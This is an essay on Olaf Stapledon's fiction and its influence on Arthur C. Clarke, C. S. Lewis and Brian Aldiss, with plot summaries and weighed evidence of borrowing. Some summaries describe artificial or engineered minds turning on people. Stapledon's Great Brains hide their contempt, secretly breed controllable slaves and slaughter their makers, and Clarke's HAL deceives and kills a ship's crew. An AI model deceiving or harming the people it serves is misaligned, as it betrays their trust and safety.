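# Olaf Stapledon's influence on Arthur C. Clarke and later science fiction

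## Stapledon's novels and the minds they imagine

Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) was an English philosopher who wrote novels about the far future and about minds much larger than the human one. The two best known are *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows the human species to its extinction, and *Star Maker* (1937), which follows the universe to its end. Arthur C. Clarke, Brian Aldiss, Stanisław Lem and C. S. Lewis all read him, and critics have found his images in a good deal of later science fiction. The evidence for his influence varies in strength. Some later writers acknowledged a debt to him, but often a critic has only noticed a resemblance between two books, with no known statement from the later writer. Judging a resemblance takes some knowledge of what Stapledon wrote and what others had written before him.

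Stapledon spent most of his life on the Wirral peninsula, near Liverpool. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Stapledon, Olaf*, he studied at Oxford, worked without enthusiasm in the family shipping office at Port Said, and won the Croix de Guerre with a Quaker-funded ambulance unit in the First World War. He took a doctorate in philosophy in 1925 and admitted to living "chiefly on dividends and other ill-gotten gains". His first philosophical book, *A Modern Theory of Ethics*, came out in 1929. The encyclopedia traces his fiction to a conviction in that book that human faculties are hopelessly inadequate for discovering truth. Each of his major novels uses a speculative device to get past that limit.

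In the preface to *Last and First Men* (1930), Stapledon described the book as "an essay in myth creation" rather than a forecast, and called prophecy futile except in the simplest matters. He defined a true myth as one that expresses, often tragically, the highest admirations possible within a culture. A false myth goes beyond what the culture can believe, or admires something less than its best. To keep his own myth believable, he pestered scientific friends in Liverpool for facts, since a merely fantastic story would have had little power over readers in 1930. The human race fails in the book because he thought an adequate myth had to admit the tragedy of a whole race, though he hoped in the same preface that the real future would go better.

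In a second introduction, one of the Last Men, the final human species, says that he is dictating the book through Stapledon's brain and that every word is true. Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, argues that this claim cancels the hope in the preface, since a true history of a doomed race leaves nothing to hope for. This reading is perhaps too literal, because Stapledon had just told his readers that the narrator was a pretence.

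### The Great Brains

*Last and First Men* covers two billion years and eighteen human species, of which ours is the first. The fourth, the Great Brains, are made by the Third Men, a small, big-handed people whose chief art is reshaping living things. One party of the Third Men argues that machines have overtaken the human hand but that "brain will never be outclassed". They propose to grow a human being who is almost all brain, with machines performing every bodily function they can. The governing caste objects that such a creature would lack all harmony. Most people agree, but a few members of the caste start the work in secret.

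The first brain to survive for any length of time is twelve feet across, with an electric pump for a heart. It goes mad and dies at the age of four. Four centuries later the experimenters build a round ferro-concrete tower some forty feet wide, line it with pigeon-holes, and induce the cells of an embryo's brain to spread into them. Pipes carry blood and chemicals to every compartment. This brain takes eight years to reach the mentality of a newborn baby and nearly fifty to reach that of a bright adolescent. Ten years after that, it has learned everything its makers can teach and realized that much of what they taught is foolish.

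It comes to power without a fight. It has almost no instincts except curiosity and a liking for making things, and at first it ignores politics. Then it begins to enjoy suggesting solutions to social problems. People ask for more of its advice, and it eventually becomes an autocrat. It feels nothing for its subjects, but it has worked out their psychology accurately enough to manage them, and it learns to hide its contempt for their religion.

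After some three thousand years, the first Great Brain wants colleagues for its research and has others built. About ten thousand Great Brains eventually occupy mountain tops, deserts and the ocean floor, talking to one another by a sort of radio telepathy, while the Third Men farm and manufacture for them. The research stalls after another three thousand years. The Great Brains decide to multiply themselves a thousandfold, work the Third Men harder, and slaughter all useless animals, which the Third Men consider sacrilege. Third Men who rebel think they can easily stop the Great Brains by cutting the electric cables or withholding food. Some of the Great Brains starve, but the Great Brains have secretly been breeding a docile strain of Third Men whose wills they can control from a distance. They use an army of these slaves to kill all the other Third Men except for a few specimens kept in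 cages.

Victory brings the Great Brains no closer to the truth. They suppose that they need a better kind of brain tissue and torture the captives for thousands of years in search of it. They discover that the captives value love, art and bodily life with the same clear conviction that they themselves have about knowledge. The Great Brains lack insight into values because, they conclude, they have neither bodies nor lower brain tissues, and they cannot repair this in themselves. Since they care most for knowing, they decide to make a being that can know more than they can, and to reach their goal "vicariously" through it. They create the Fifth Men, giants with whole bodies and a full range of feeling. The Great Brains fail to understand them, try to tyrannise over them, and die in the war that follows, starved or blown to pieces.

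In the novel, nerve cells do the thinking and the machinery only keeps them fed and warm, though a reader today may well picture a computer in a tower. The self-regulating machines that Stapledon imagines running the mines and farms of the Fifth Men have no minds. His phrase "living and even intelligent machines" refers to the enslaved Third Men.

### The group mind of the Last Men

The Last Men, the eighteenth human species, live on Neptune. Their designers also wanted a mind greater than their own, but they knew that a single brain could not safely exceed a certain weight, so they spread the new mind over many bodies. The Last Men form sexual groups of ninety-six, drawn from many sub-sexes with different temperaments. Each member's brain contains a special organ that is useless by itself. When all ninety-six organs work together, linked by radiation, they form a single group mind that perceives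 the world from all the bodies at once and understands things that no member could understand alone.

Individuals keep their own identities when they join the group mind. During the episode they carry on with their jobs and even their conversations, competently enough, in what Stapledon calls "a profound absent-mindedness". Afterwards they are separate people again, with gardens to potter in and foibles to laugh at. They cannot retain what they saw as a group, but they remember how it bears on their own conduct. A group may remain the same mind even after all its members have been replaced over the ages, but it does not exist apart from the people who make it up.

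Very rarely, the whole species wakes as a single racial mind, supported by a million million brains. The first awakening lasts for one circuit of Neptune's moon. A later one lasts a whole Neptunian year, and by then the Last Men know that they are going to die. A nearby star has caught a kind of disease, its radiation will infect the sun, and they cannot move their planet away fast enough. They begin scattering seeds of life among the stars, with very little hope of success.

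The narrator's final message comes twenty thousand years later. Radiation has damaged the Last Men's higher brain centres, the racial mind has vanished and the groups have lost their unity. Envy, murder and policemen have returned. The Last Men have outlived the group mind and can no longer remember what was so good about it. The youngest of them consoles the others with a speech about the beauty of having been human, but he too doubts whether their suffering serves any purpose in the universe.

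### From linked worlds to the Star Maker

Stapledon's *Star Maker* begins with an Englishman sitting on a hill above his suburb one night, worrying about his marriage and the state of the world. He finds himself without a body, travels through space and time, and joins other explorers in a single observing mind. They witness a series of mergers, each on a larger scale than the last.

In Stapledon's novels, a planet can wake as one mind when telepathy and social ties bind its people as closely as the parts of a nervous system. Such a world is not necessarily good. Some go mad from an excess of the same desire for community that woke them, and wage religious wars across the galaxy. Others become so detached that they face their own murder with "a sort of bright exultation" and do not call for help.

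After the mad empires fall, the surviving worlds ring their stars with artificial planets (an early picture of what is now called a Dyson sphere), and whole planetary systems become persons. The stars are alive too. They have suffered in bewilderment while the planets steered them about, and they start exploding to get rid of the planets, which they see as pests. After a ruinous war, the stars and the worlds make peace and together form a mind of the whole galaxy. About twenty such galactic minds link up by telepathy into the first, stunted version of the cosmic mind, the group mind of the universe. By this time most of the stars are dead. The cosmic mind fully wakes only when a little more than half the population of the galaxies has joined, and for a moment it faces its creator.

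The cosmic mind expects its maker to love it and has thought of itself as fit to be the bride of God. Instead it finds something like an artist who is pleased with a finished work but sees its flaws and is "already lusting for fresh creation". The cosmic mind cries out that the creature is nobler than its maker. Then it feels ashamed, worships its maker, and decides that it is enough to have been a rough sketch for something better. It also foresees its own death. The worlds run short of energy, their populations fall too low to support a shared mind, the telepathic links break, and the few survivors live on in isolation until they starve, freeze or blow themselves up.

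In the preface to *Star Maker*, Stapledon remarked that the book "is no novel at all". H. G. Wells, whose scientific romances had set the pattern for the field, wrote to him in June 1937 that Stapledon was still looking for a formula for the whole universe, something Wells had given up years ago. Canavan, who quotes the letter, reads *Star Maker* as a failure on Stapledon's own terms, because he hoped that the widest possible view would console, but each step to a wider view makes the despair worse. This reading is hard to dispute as a description of the plot, but it accounts less well for the cosmic mind's response, which is "a strange peace and a strange joy".

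### The colony in *Odd John*

Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) is far smaller in scale. John is a mutant, born into an ordinary family, with mental powers that no normal human has. He uses telepathy to search for others like himself and gathers about two dozen of these "supernormals". According to a review at Fantasy Literature, he takes them to a remote South Pacific island in a yacht and an aeroplane of his own design. *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon* (Kratz, 2019) describes the colony's purpose as spiritual perfection, away from human interference. When the world powers discover the island and prepare to invade, the colonists destroy themselves rather than fight.

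Like the Great Brains, John's people treat lesser humans as material. According to Black Gate's *Let's Found a New Species*, John stabs a policeman to death at ten to avoid attention after a burglary. Later he and his companions kill the crew of a boat they had set out to rescue, and they clear the site of their colony by inducing the islanders to commit mass suicide. The SF Encyclopedia adds eugenic experiments on ordinary humans, which it calls proto-Nazi, and describes the outside world's hostility as understandable.

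All the minds in these books are living beings, and all of them meet a bad end. The Fifth Men flourish for a time after the Great Brains fall, but then they fall too. Canavan sees this as the difference between Stapledon's tragedies and traditional ones, in which some renewal follows the fall. The difference is a useful test for later fiction about transcendence, the passage of a person or a species into a form of mind beyond the human. A story that stops at the moment of passage, or treats it as a lasting triumph, leaves out the downfall that Stapledon included in every version.

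### Haldane and Bernal

Several of these images were in print before 1930. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane included a story, "The Last Judgment", in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927). The Spectator (1927) summarised the plot: the tides slowly alter the moon's motion until it draws close and breaks up, ending life on Earth, but by then people have colonised Venus, and their descendants tell the tale. The story is set some forty million years ahead. To live on Venus, the colonists breed a new kind of human that can bear the heat and the lack of oxygen. Haldane also gave these humans a sense that picks up radio waves, so that the voice of the community reaches each of them at every moment, even in sleep.

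Haldane's story closely resembles *Last and First Men*, in which a falling moon also drives humanity to Venus and a remote descendant also tells the story. Stapledon thanked half a dozen friends and advisers by name in his 1930 preface, but not Haldane, so the preface doesn't show that this strong resemblance came from Haldane's influence.

The physicist J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, a short speculative essay, in 1929. Bernal proposed large artificial globes in space as homes for a growing population. He also imagined people whose brains are transferred to a mechanical housing with new senses and limbs when their bodies wear out, and he thought that such brains might be wired together into a compound mind that would outlast its members. In the preface to *Star Maker*, Stapledon credited Bernal's "fascinating little book" with certain ideas about artificial planets,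 but did not mention the brains or the linked minds.

A later writer who describes a brain without a body, or many people sharing one consciousness, could have taken the idea from Bernal or Haldane without reading Stapledon. A stronger case for Stapledon's influence needs either the writer's acknowledgement or a more specific similarity, such as a ruling intellect that discovers what it lost along with its body, or a universal mind whose maker examines it and moves on.

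### How the books reached their readers

*Last and First Men* caused something of a sensation in 1930, and writers and critics praised it. It reached public libraries, where Clarke came across it as a boy. According to the SF Encyclopedia, readers later nearly forgot it for a time. Stapledon described his work as "fantastic fiction of a semi-philosophical kind" and at first did not know that science fiction existed as a magazine genre. He was surprised when its fans acclaimed him in the 1940s, and even more surprised when somebody showed him the magazines.

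The encyclopedia suggests that historians of modern literature ignored Stapledon partly because of his late fame as a science fiction writer. Some critics of science fiction also overlooked him. Kingsley Amis left him out of *New Maps of Hell* (1960), a survey of the field, presumably because he had not written for the magazines and his books are hard to excerpt for anthologies.

Reprints kept the novels available. The 1953 American omnibus *To the End of Time* included *Star Maker*, *Odd John* and an abridged *Last and First Men*. Penguin reissued *Last and First Men* in the early 1960s with a preface by Aldiss, and Dover paired it with *Star Maker* in 1968. *Last and First Men* entered the public domain in the United States in 2026. That February, the website HILOBROW began serialising an excerpt. The first instalment, *Last and First Men (1)*, is the chapter on the making of the first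 Great Brain.

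## Arthur C. Clarke: his own account, "Childhood's End" and "2001"

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was about thirteen when he found *Last and First Men* in the library in Minehead, his home town in Somerset. He told the story in *Last and first man of vision* (1995), a review of Robert Crossley's biography of Stapledon for Times Higher Education, and dated the find to 1931. Before returning the book, he wrote a detailed synopsis of its two billion years and copied out its five time scales, charts that cover longer and longer periods. The shortest runs from 2000 BC to AD 4000. On the longest, the birth of the planets and the end of man are an eighth of an inch apart. Clarke therefore knew the plot in detail well before he published any fiction.

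### Clarke's statements of debt

Writers on Stapledon often quote two of Clarke's tributes. One is "No book before or since ever had such an impact on my imagination". It comes from *Of Sand and Stars*, an autobiographical essay that the New York Times Book Review printed on 6 March 1983. Clarke added that Stapledon's vistas of time had changed his whole outlook on the universe and influenced much of his writing ever since. He reused the essay that year to introduce his story collection *The Sentinel*. A recent blog post, *Olaf Stapledon*, misquotes the tribute, replacing "ever had" with "has had".

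In the other tribute, also written in 1983, in a preface to Stapledon's work, Clarke said that no other book had a greater influence on his life. The dust jacket of Crossley's biography quoted the remark, and Clarke called it accurate in his review. He repeated it in the January 2008 issue of the magazine Locus, two months before he died. *Arthur's Favourites*, a page on a website about Clarke, reprints the remark and lists *Childhood's End* as one of his two favourites among his own books.

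Clarke's 1983 essay lists three equally important discoveries of his boyhood, although its famous sentence singles out Stapledon's novel. The other two were an issue of the magazine *Amazing Stories* and David Lasser's *The Conquest of Space* (1931), the first book in English about flight to the Moon and planets. Paul Gilster's *Arthur C. Clarke* (2013), on the website Centauri Dreams, credits Stapledon with giving Clarke his vision of the cosmos and Lasser with giving him the idea that people could travel there.

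Clarke's dates are a little unreliable. The essay dates the library find to 1930 and describes him as chairman of the British Interplanetary Society when he invited Stapledon to lecture, but according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Clarke, Arthur C*, he was between two terms as chairman at the time.

In these acknowledgements, Clarke thanked Stapledon for a sense of scale but did not say which scenes in his own novels came from him. He was more specific in a piece on creationism published in 1984, where he credited *Last and First Men* with the idea that a higher intelligence might seed the galaxy with life designed to evolve. He also seems to have borrowed a subtitle from Stapledon. The bibliography for Gary Westfahl's *Arthur C. Clarke* (2018) shows that Clarke's *Imperial Earth* (1975) was first published in London with the subtitle *A Fantasy of Love and Discord*, which Stapledon had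 used for *Sirius* (1944), his novel about a dog with human-level intelligence.

### The 1948 lecture

Clarke met Stapledon only once. Clarke persuaded him to address the British Interplanetary Society, a group of space-flight enthusiasts, and on 9 October 1948 Stapledon read them a paper at an art school in Charing Cross Road, London. The society promised "profound ethical, philosophical and religious questions" in its advertisement, which *Star Maker: The Philosophy of Olaf Stapledon* (2011) quotes. The press mostly found the lecture funny, and Time magazine reported that it had "hit an altitude record".

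In *Interplanetary Man?* (1948), Stapledon assumed people would reach the planets within a few decades if they did not destroy themselves first. He doubted they would find anyone there, and he suggested altering both the planets and the colonists. He thought Tibetans might be the best stock for Mars, and that colonists on Jupiter might need four legs to carry their weight and two or three trunks to serve as hands.

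Stapledon then asked what people should want the planets for. He rejected luxury, which would turn people into spoilt children, and power for its own sake, since a species that only wants to leave a big mark on the solar system is no better than a boy throwing stones at windows. He thought the planets were worth having if they served what he called the spirit, meaning a fuller awareness of the universe and of other people, with feeling and action to match. His ideal was "personality-in-community", a society of very different individuals who understand and respect one another. He suggested that several human species, each on its own world, could pool their views of the universe and perhaps reach levels of mind that nobody can yet conceive.

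Clarke opened the discussion and kept closer to engineering than Stapledon had. He thought Stapledon had made interstellar flight sound too hard, since efficient atomic rockets might exceed 90 per cent of the speed of light and reach the nearest stars in five or ten years. Stapledon had mentioned telepathy between worlds, and Clarke joked that the society's technical committee would be most annoyed if clairvoyants got to Mars first. His one major objection was that humanity could never take part in a galactic culture. Even a dozen worlds, he argued, would strain the human mind to the utmost, and a galaxy would be perhaps a thousand million times more complex. When he reread this in 1995, after watching the United Nations struggle with a few countries, he decided that a dozen had been wildly optimistic.

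If human minds cannot cope with a galaxy, we will have to stop being human to join one. Clarke explored this idea in "Childhood's End", published five years after the lecture.

### *Childhood's End*

In *Childhood's End* (1953), alien ships appear over the world's cities. The Overlords who command them abolish war and poverty, but hide for fifty years because they look like devils. People live comfortably and create very little. Then a small boy, Jeffrey Greggson, begins to dream of real planets under other suns, and his baby sister starts moving objects without touching them. Soon all the young children on Earth have changed. Karellen, the chief Overlord on Earth, tells the parents that the Overmind, a vast non-material mind, is about to absorb their children. The Overlords serve the Overmind and came to keep the children safe during the transformation.

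Jeffrey's dreams resemble the journey in *Star Maker*, whose narrator also leaves his body and visits one strange world after another. The children's transformation is less like those in Stapledon's work. His new human species evolve over ages, or their predecessors design them and make many mistakes. Clarke's children change within a single generation, and no human designs or chooses the change.

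The two writers differ most over what happens to the individual. Karellen compares the children to the cells of a body, which have no separate identity but together are far greater than any human being. The children's faces go blank and they forget their parents. Stapledon's Last Men return from the group mind to their gardens and their foibles, and his 1948 lecture made respect between distinct persons the whole point of community. He also imagined cruder unions, such as the cloud-like Martians who invade Earth in *Last and First Men*, but he never presented them as an ideal.

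Stapledon and Clarke also differ in point of view. *The Earth is My Footstool*, a piece published by the British Interplanetary Society, argues that Stapledon's superhumans are never beyond human comprehension and that alien minds can join human ones in a single "communal mind". In *Childhood's End*, Clarke gives readers no access to the children's minds. The last man alive, Jan Rodricks, watches them from a distance and cannot tell what they are doing or why.

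The Overmind and the cosmic mind are both made up of many species. The worlds of *Star Maker* build the cosmic mind themselves, and it dies with them, whereas the Overmind already exists and takes in species when they are ready. It has left "the tyranny of matter" behind, as Karellen puts it, and nothing suggests that it will die. Clarke also left out the meeting with a creator, the scene to which all of *Star Maker* leads.

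The Overlords are the best evidence of Stapledon's influence on the novel. They are cleverer than any human being, but their species has reached an evolutionary dead end and can never join the Overmind, only tend others who will. Stapledon's Great Brains are in much the same position when they create the Fifth Men to know what they themselves cannot. Neither Bernal's essay nor Haldane's story has so close a parallel. The Great Brains are tyrants, though, while Karellen is courteous and rather sad. Clarke is not known to have connected them, so the resemblance does not establish influence.

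Another possible link is Stapledon's answer, after his lecture, that humanity would lose the will to live if a superior race turned Earth into a reservation. Clarke repeated this answer in his 1995 review, and it describes the Overlords' Earth quite well. However, Clarke wrote "Guardian Angel", the story that grew into the novel's opening, in 1946, so the lecture came too late to suggest the Overlords' arrival. It may have influenced the later chapters about a bored and idle humanity.

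At the end of *Childhood's End*, the children consume the substance of the Earth and rise into the Overmind. In Stapledon, a downfall always follows such an ascent, but Clarke's children suffer none. The tragedy falls on the people they leave behind. The blog post *Clarke's Utopian Vision* calls the novel "sombre and lugubrious at best", and Cox-Strong, in *Utopian Wasteland*, reads the Overlords' golden age as a façade hiding an apocalypse they intended from the start. That reading is a little harsh, since the Overlords are following orders and pity the parents.

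### Fiedler's claim and Clarke's reply

The American critic Leslie Fiedler linked *Childhood's End* to a different Stapledon book, *Odd John*. In *Olaf Stapledon: A Man Divided* (1983), he wrote that Clarke's novel "made fully explicit" the mythological meanings that Stapledon's had left half implicit. The comparison has some basis, since both books are about children who leave humanity behind and both contain an island colony that destroys itself, although Clarke's colonists are ordinary people who have lost their children.

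Clarke quoted the claim in his 1995 review and said it startled and flattered him. "I had absolutely no idea," he wrote, adding that few writers know what they are doing until the critics condescend to enlighten them.

Clarke's reply is awkward to use as evidence because he was joking. At face value, he denied deliberately reworking *Odd John*. He did not deny having read it, and in the same paragraph he said it still had no rivals among stories about supermen, but he did not say whether he had read it before 1953. His denial also cannot rule out an influence he only half remembered. The reply has no bearing on *Last and First Men*, which he had credited with influencing much of his writing.

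### *The City and the Stars*

John Pierce, a columnist for the American magazine Reason, made much bolder claims in *Science Fiction in Perspective* (1973). He found an echo of the cosmic mind in *Childhood's End* and again in *2001*, or at least in Clarke's share of it rather than the director Stanley Kubrick's. He also said that Clarke could not have written *The City and the Stars* (1956) without *Last and First Men* and *Star Maker*. Pierce cited no passages, and he credited Stapledon just as briefly with influencing Poul Anderson, James Blish and Ursula Le Guin.

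*The City and the Stars* takes place in the far future in Diaspar, a perfect, unchanging city on an Earth that has turned to desert. A young man called Alvin gets out, finds an old spaceship and learns that his people's history is mostly false. Clarke began the story as early as 1937, published a shorter version, *Against the Fall of Night*, in 1948, and then replaced about three quarters of the prose.

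Pierce could have made a better case from the plot. Alvin learns that the ancient peoples of the galaxy had tried to build a mind without a body, because bodies and senses distort every creature's picture of the universe. Their first attempt, the Mad Mind, went insane and devastated much of the galaxy. A later one, Vanamonde, is sane and immensely powerful, but still a child. The Great Brains begin in much the same way, with a mad first attempt and a slow-growing successor. But the Great Brains come to regret having no bodies, and Clarke draws no such moral. Both books also have a moon that threatens to fall on the Earth, though Haldane had used that idea earlier.

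Clarke named a different source, John W. Campbell's 1934 magazine story "Twilight". In *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!* (1999), a collection of his essays, he wrote that it had "certainly influenced" *Against the Fall of Night*. In Campbell's story, machines keep running empty cities after people have lost their curiosity, a situation similar to Diaspar's. Pierce's "could not" is therefore too strong. Clarke's long immersion in Stapledon's work makes Stapledon's influence likely, but "Twilight" is the only specific influence on this book that Clarke is known to have named.

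According to Browning's *Book Review* in the journal Fafnir, Westfahl also suggests that Campbell may have influenced Clarke significantly as an editor who wanted science fiction to work like a thought experiment. Westfahl warns critics against finding Milton or Homer in Clarke, who mostly read non-fiction. The warning hardly applies to Stapledon, whose charts Clarke had copied out by hand. The SF Encyclopedia gives Lord Dunsany, the Irish fantasy writer, much of the credit for Clarke's poetic style, but calls the example of Stapledon and similar British authors "ultimately more telling". A critic in Locus' *Yesterday's Tomorrows* also sees Stapledon's influence in Clarke's thin characters, since people look much alike against the size of the universe.

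### *2001: A Space Odyssey*

Clarke wrote the script of the film *2001* (1968) with Kubrick. His novel of the same name explains much that the film does not, including the history of the aliens who built the monoliths, the black slabs that guide human evolution.

In the novel these builders start as creatures of flesh and blood. They explore the galaxy, find nothing more precious than mind, and encourage it wherever it shows promise, including among the ape-men of Africa. Once their machines are better than their bodies, they move their brains, and later only their thoughts, into metal and plastic, becoming spaceships themselves. Finally they learn to store their thoughts in light and become beings of radiation, free of "the tyranny of matter". Karellen uses the same phrase in "Childhood's End", published fifteen years earlier.

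This follows Bernal's sequence almost step for step. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal first imagines human brains rehoused and linked together, then a humanity that consists of atoms scattered through space, communicates by radiation and perhaps turns entirely into light. Stapledon's minds do not develop this way, and even the cosmic mind needs living populations.

Clarke knew Bernal's essay and called it the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made. He could also have picked up a little of it through Stapledon. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Robert Crossley* (2021), the biographer says that Stapledon received a copy as a gift in February 1936, in time to affect *Star Maker*. But while Stapledon took the idea of artificial planets from Bernal, he did not take the passage into light.

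The monolith builders' conduct resembles Stapledon's fiction more than their history does. In *Star Maker*, an advanced race helps younger worlds but stays hidden so as not to damage their independence of mind. The builders also stay hidden while helping, unlike the Overlords, who govern openly. Clarke calls the builders farmers who sow, much as Stapledon's Last Men scatter seeds of life among the stars, an idea Clarke had singled out. Pierce's comparison with the cosmic mind is weaker because *2001* has no single mind of the universe.

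The astronaut David Bowman ends the novel as the Star-Child, an infant of enormous power who returns to Earth and sets off the nuclear weapons in orbit. He is one person with Bowman's memories, not part of a group mind, and he has not yet decided what to do next. A child with the human race at his mercy is closer to Odd John than to the Last Men, but the book ends before anything can go wrong for him. Clarke was more cautious in the three sequels. According to Browning's summary of Westfahl's account, the Star-Child returns to recognisably human form and the monoliths turn out to be fallible devices made by "all too human" aliens.

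HAL, the spaceship's computer, kills most of the crew and may remind a reader of the Great Brains in *Last and First Men*. Both depend on a supply that people can cut off, though the rebellious Third Men failed to stop the Brains and Bowman succeeds in stopping HAL. They have little else in common. HAL breaks down because its orders require it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, whereas the Great Brains kill to get on with their research. The novel places HAL in the history of electronic computing and names two real scientists, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, among its pioneers. In *The Lost Worlds of 2001* (1972), Clarke traced the character to a walking robot called Socrates. He is not known to have named Stapledon as a source for HAL.

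Crossley thinks the Great Brains seem to anticipate artificial intelligence. In 1995, Clarke wrote that they reminded him of people watching television, because they stayed in their "concrete igloos" and roamed the world through mobile sense organs, much as viewers do with a remote control. He had just read that, in the United States, 18 per cent of women and half that share of men would sooner go a week without sex than without the remote, and he concluded that the Great Brains might be nearer than Stapledon had imagined.

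## Brian Aldiss, Stanisław Lem and C. S. Lewis as readers of Stapledon

### C. S. Lewis

C. S. Lewis (1898–1963), the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, admired Stapledon's imagination but detested his philosophy. In 1943 Clarke wrote to Lewis to object to how Lewis's novels treated people who hoped to explore space. Their villain, Weston, is a physicist who means to spread humanity from planet to planet at any cost. In his reply, quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* (2015), Lewis granted that few scientists were budding Westons, but thought that a view much like Weston's was on the way. He named Stapledon, Haldane and the biologist C. H. Waddington as examples. As evidence against Stapledon, he said only that "Star Gazer" (he meant *Star Maker*) "ends in sheer devil worship".

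Lewis did not explain the charge, but the novel's climax makes it fairly clear. The creator understands every creature with full sympathy, but contemplation matters more to him. In the passage that Canavan quotes, he feels "cruel delight" at each horror and glee when the virtuous fall. "And yet I worshipped!" the narrator adds. Christians worship God for his goodness as well as his power, and a spirit who enjoys the ruin of good people closely resembles the devil.

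Lewis's phrase is a harsh but fair description of that scene, though it is less fair to Stapledon's ethics. In the same letter, Lewis called a race that pursues power through technology with complete indifference to ethics "a cancer in the universe". Stapledon's mad empires fit that description, and he condemned them too. His narrator is horrified by the creator he worships and returns to his hill convinced that the struggle for a decent human community is still urgent.

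On 28 December 1938, Lewis told Roger Lancelyn Green, later his biographer, that *Last and First Men* and an essay in Haldane's *Possible Worlds* had "immediately spurred" him to write *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938). Both took space travel seriously, he wrote, and both had the "desperately immoral outlook" that he tried to pillory in the character of Weston. The letter is printed in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *C.S. Lewis’ 1st SciFi Fan Letters* (2019). Lewis acknowledged his debt to Stapledon more exactly than Clarke did in his tributes, because he named both the book and the character it provoked.

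Lewis called David Lindsay's *A Voyage to Arcturus* (1920) the "real father of my planet books", according to The Violet Apple's *c s lewis space trilogy*. Lindsay's novel uses a journey to another planet as a spiritual ordeal. Lewis could learn this method from Lindsay and still need Stapledon and Haldane as opponents.

*Out of the Silent Planet* answers them in a scene near the end. Weston defends his plan to take one planet after another for humanity to Oyarsa, the angel who rules Mars. Ransom, the philologist he has kidnapped, has to translate the speech into simple Martian, and it loses most of its grandeur. Oyarsa then asks Weston what he actually loves, and concludes that it is only the seed of his own kind. Weston cannot love the human body, since he expects his descendants to have quite different bodies, or the mind, since he would kill the thinking creatures of Mars.

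The argument works well against parts of *Last and First Men*. Its eighteen human species have little in common except descent, and the Fifth Men wipe out the intelligent sea creatures of Venus to make room for themselves. In notes for a reply to Haldane, who had written a hostile review of the trilogy, Lewis defined "scientism" as the belief that our species must survive even if it loses pity, happiness and freedom in the process. The Last Men come close to this belief when they treat scattering seeds of life as their supreme religious duty, long after they have forgotten why it matters.

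But Weston wants humanity to live for ever, and Stapledon did not think it could or should expect to. Oyarsa tells Weston that no world or race is meant to last, and that the Martians have learned to face their end without fear. The youngest of the Last Men says much the same to his companions. Lewis put Stapledon and Haldane together in his letters and drew on both for Weston, but Weston is closer to Haldane's colonists on Venus, who already plan to settle Jupiter.

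In *Perelandra* (1943), Weston has changed his creed and now serves a "Spirit" that drives life upwards. He thinks that God and the devil are two pictures of the same force. When he invites this force to enter him, the devil possesses him. The scene reads much like a dramatized version of Lewis's verdict on *Star Maker*, and the novel came out in the same year as his letter to Clarke. But Henri Bergson and Bernard Shaw had made the idea of a life force popular long before, and Lewis is not known to have tied the scene to Stapledon.

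Christianity Today's *Olaf Stapledon, Neglected Titan* (1976) claims a more concrete borrowing in *Perelandra*, where Venus is covered by water and people live on islands of floating vegetation. Lewis had certainly read *Last and First Men* before he wrote *Perelandra*. In December 1962, though, he told Kingsley Amis and Brian Aldiss in a recorded conversation about science fiction that the novel began with a mental picture of floating islands. He did not say where the picture came from. He may have remembered Stapledon's islands without knowing it, but his account does not support the magazine's claim.

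The third novel, *That Hideous Strength* (1945), is about a scientific institute that plans to remake England and keeps a murderer's severed head alive. In the preface, reprinted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *Two Different Prefaces to C.S. Lewis’ “That Hideous Strength”* (2014), Lewis says he believes that one of the book's central ideas came from conversations with a scientific colleague, before he found a similar idea in Stapledon. He adds that if he is mistaken, he would "feel no shame to borrow" from so inventive a writer.

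Lewis did not say which idea he meant. The obvious candidate is the Head, which gives orders from its bracket on the wall much as the Great Brains do from their towers. The Head has at least one other known source, a newspaper story about a German experiment on a dog's head. Lewis's biographers Green and Walter Hooper, quoted by a commenter at A Pilgrim in Narnia, report that he admitted this debt. Unlike the Great Brains, the Head does no thinking, because demons are speaking through it. One of the institute's scientists hopes to free the mind from organic life altogether, which Lewis plainly thinks monstrous. Stapledon's Great Brains come to regret having no bodies, so the two men agreed on this point, though Lewis gave no sign of noticing.

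Lewis's opinion of Stapledon as an artist stayed high. In a 1955 talk, "On Science Fiction", he said that *Last and First Men* was a new form, the pseudo-history, rather than a novel, and that this form was right for its theme. Smilde, in *Quotations and Allusions*, a set of notes to *That Hideous Strength*, concludes that Lewis wanted to put science fiction to new and better uses.

### Brian Aldiss

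Aldiss (1925–2017), an English novelist and critic, did more than anyone else to revive interest in Stapledon. He discovered *Last and First Men* as a young soldier in the Burma campaign and, by his own account, stole the copy. In his introduction to the 1963 Penguin edition, he wrote that the book had impressed him deeply and influenced his own fiction. Clarke acknowledged a similar influence.

Brian Aldiss made his larger case for Stapledon in *Billion Year Spree* (1973), a history of science fiction. He dated the genre from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and described it as a search for a definition of humanity that would stand up to modern science. Stapledon belongs near the centre of the field under that description. Aldiss gave him about half a dozen pages, praised his "chill but intoxicating" atmosphere, and complained that the "funeral masons and morticians" of English literature had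 ignored him completely.

In *Trillion Year Spree* (1986), the enlarged version he wrote with David Wingrove, Aldiss called *Star Maker* "the one great grey holy book of science fiction". Canavan also quotes Aldiss's list of books that it should stand beside, huge and foolhardy works such as Thomas Hardy's *The Dynasts* and perhaps *Paradise Lost*. The comparison answers the usual complaint about Stapledon's characters, since few readers go to Milton for realistic characters.

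In *Undertaking Stapledon*, Philmus (1984) credits this advocacy with helping to bring about the first three books devoted almost wholly to Stapledon. His review suggests that Aldiss may have regretted one of them, by Leslie Fiedler, whose claim about *Childhood's End* had amused Clarke. Fiedler got the name of the scientist in *Sirius* wrong throughout, misquoted Aldiss, and treated Stapledon as a schizophrenic and a dupe of the Communists. He also saw the influence of *The Time Machine* in Stapledon's early work, without mentioning Stapledon's statement that until 1936 he had read only two of H. G. Wells's stories, "The Star" and *The War of the Worlds*. Aldiss was kinder, writing in the *Times Literary Supplement* that Fiedler had gone a long way towards reviving interest in Stapledon.

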